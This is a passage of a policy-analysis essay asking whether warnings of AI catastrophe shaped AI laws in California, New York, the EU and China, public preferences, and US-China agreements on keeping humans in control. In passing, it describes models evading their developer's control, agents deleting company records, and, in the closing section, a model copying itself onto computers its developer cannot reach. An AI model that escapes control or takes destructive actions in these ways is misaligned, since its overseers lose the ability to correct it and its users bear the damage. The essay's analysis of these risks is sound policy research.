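The American mismatch looks smaller once we consider that the warnings about extinction come mostly from scientists and companies, not from the people who could pass a federal law. In September 2026 Trump called the fear of extinction a "hoax", according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). His framing matches federal policy, though this doesn't show that one caused the other. He might reject the fear because it would justify regulation that he opposes for other reasons.

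California gives better evidence, since its governor decided on two AI safety bills in a row. In 2024 Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to prevent catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down. In September 2025 he signed a milder one, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Supporters of both bills warned of catastrophe, and the main difference was how much each bill required of companies, several of which had fought the first. The framing seems to have helped put the subject on the agenda, while industry interests limited what the state required.

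Existing rules cover surprisingly similar risks. California's law covers cyberattacks, help with weapons of mass destruction, and models that evade their developer's control. New York's, signed in December 2025, covers catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The EU's code of practice adds harmful manipulation to these risks. The code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign it must show another way that they meet the AI Act's requirements.

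All three also set deadlines for reporting incidents. California allows 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, and New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Zhang and colleagues write that other jurisdictions are "independently" reaching conclusions similar to China's. That is doubtful, because leading companies were already using safety frameworks before the EU, California and New York passed their AI laws, and lawmakers there probably drew on those frameworks. If so, the frameworks did more to shape the rules than any country's way of talking about AI.

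### China's emergency plans and rules for agents

Chinese officials have started to plan for AI emergencies, though they sound calmer than American scientists. In February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. Two months later Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. In September 2025 the standards committee TC260 issued a guide for companies that offer generative AI. The guide divides incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and covers preparation, monitoring, response and recovery.

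Zhang and colleagues infer from the national plan that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes caused by AI. They may be reading too much into a list, since "AI security" could include hacked chatbots and floods of false news, which are also emergencies for a government that controls information closely. They themselves find that China's current rules are mainly about content and ordinary security, and they recommend that China require developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safeguards.

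Scientists' warnings may have contributed to the plans. In September 2024, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and other experts signed an international statement urging governments to prepare for AI emergencies. TC260 published a draft of its guide three months later. But China has had a unified emergency system since the early 2000s, with the same four phases for floods, accidents and epidemics. It could add AI to that system with little effort, even if its leaders thought a catastrophe unlikely. The timing is consistent with both explanations, and no one has traced the influence of individuals on the plans as clearly as on the safety institute.

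In May 2026, China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. Users should keep the final say over what an agent decides by itself. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with poisoned training data and manipulated algorithms.

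This applies the vocabulary of loss of control much more directly to actual products than TC260's broad framework did. The guidelines' force is less clear. The Straits Times describes them as requirements, but the word "guidelines" suggests something weaker than China's 2023 rules for generative AI. In August 2026 a Chinese diplomat said the country was still accelerating research into a broader AI law.

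AI agents are a simpler explanation for the guidelines than a change in framing. An agent can delete a company's records, which is a different risk from a chatbot producing forbidden content. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment, cited in The News International, says Chinese regulators shifted their focus this year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. Regulators anywhere might do the same as the products change, whether or not they were aware of existential risk.

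### Public preferences and persuasive messages

Framing could also affect policy through voters. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults to study what people want from AI regulation in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They ran the survey in December 2025, with at least 2,000 respondents in each country.

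The survey included a conjoint experiment, in which participants chose between invented proposals. Each proposal favored safety or innovation, government or company oversight, and national or international rules. These features varied at random, so researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favored safety over innovation, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. This understates the preference for safety, because in some pairs both proposals favored safety or both favored innovation. If the features varied independently, that happened in about half the pairs, and about 62 percent of people would have chosen the safety proposal in the rest.

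The preference for safety over innovation was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. In China it pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. This gives some support to the idea that Western publics put more weight on safety. But Chinese participants were among the strongest supporters of regulating AI in general, and no country's participants preferred innovation.

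The experiment concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so the results don't measure fear of extinction. Participants who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly, as we would expect if framing matters. But Lundgren and Tallberg randomized the proposals rather than people's beliefs about risk, so they can't tell whether alarming people would make them want stricter rules or whether some people are more cautious about everything.

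They also found that policy often differs from what the public wants. American policy, which emphasizes innovation and company-led governance, was furthest from what participants generally wanted, including those in America, while the EU's approach came closest. Participants with high incomes, university education and professional jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than others did. If officials resemble this group, they may feel less pressure to regulate than the overall results suggest.

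A preference affects policy only if people act on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings might lead Americans to sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 people eighteen messages, three on each of six themes. Participants answered fifteen questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

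Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Inequality and mental health ranked lower, and existential risk came last. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

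The test compared messages with one another, so it can't show that any of them would get someone to act. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and seldom saw a political problem. Each theme also had only three messages. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and different messages about extinction might have done better. Trippenbach and colleagues work in advocacy and want the public to demand regulation, but their result is awkward for campaigners who rely on warnings of extinction.

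They add that few people searched the web for "AI extinction" even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Yet the same statement helped Chinese scientists persuade their government to take AI safety seriously. The extinction framing may therefore influence policy mainly through experts and officials rather than public opinion. Both studies predate the public warnings of September 2026, which may have changed this.

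### Do catastrophe narratives narrow the options?

A framing might also affect policy by ruling out options, as Oldenburg and Papyshev argue. They compared how each camp's manifestos describe the desired future, what is wrong with society now, the role of science and how much power people have over AI. Someone who believes that a superintelligence may soon kill everyone may consider a law on automated hiring, public ownership of data or stronger trade unions irrelevant.

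The same reasoning applies to other stories. Someone who thinks the country that leads in AI will dominate the world may reject any limit on AI because it would help rival countries. Oldenburg and Papyshev also criticize accelerationists, and they recommend pragmatic regulation over all such dogmatism.

They rely on manifestos, which are poor evidence of what legislators do. European lawmakers, for example, adopted separate rules for AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and for the most capable models in the same act. Concern about catastrophe did not prevent them from regulating discrimination. To test the argument properly, researchers could record which proposals a legislature considered before and after catastrophic risk became prominent. They would also need to check whether the proposals that disappeared had lost support for another reason, such as cost.

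### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China offer a final test, because leaders in both countries now talk about keeping humans in control of AI. Their officials discussed the subject before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes this as the two countries' first AI dialogue, though Biden's officials had held one with China in Geneva in May 2024.

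At the White House, Xi said AI development must be "always under human control", as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Earlier that month, Trump had told reporters, "Whoever wins with AI wins".

The two countries still agreed at the summit to a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said both leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry confirmed the dialogue and the channel in a one-page statement, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

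Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define "incident". Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

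Before Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen on November 19, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). After the meeting, he instead announced an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human taking part. Bessent is the only source for this account, which appears in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the pledge would work. In the same week, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access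 to advanced chips.

"Human control" means different things in these agreements. Requiring a general to approve every strike gives a human control over a weapon, but it wouldn't stop a model from copying itself onto computers its developer can't reach. The incident channel might help with such an escape if the government concerned detected it and chose to report it. None of the agreements limits what companies may train or release. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also see AI as a way to compete globally, which makes it hard for them to take strong action together.

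The shared language may not have caused even these modest agreements. Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's government spoke often about AI safety, while Trump's avoids the phrase and dismisses fears of extinction, yet both reached an understanding with Xi about human control of weapons. A common interest in avoiding an accidental war explains this better than a common view of AI. The two countries' interests are less obviously aligned on loss of control, and there they have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other.
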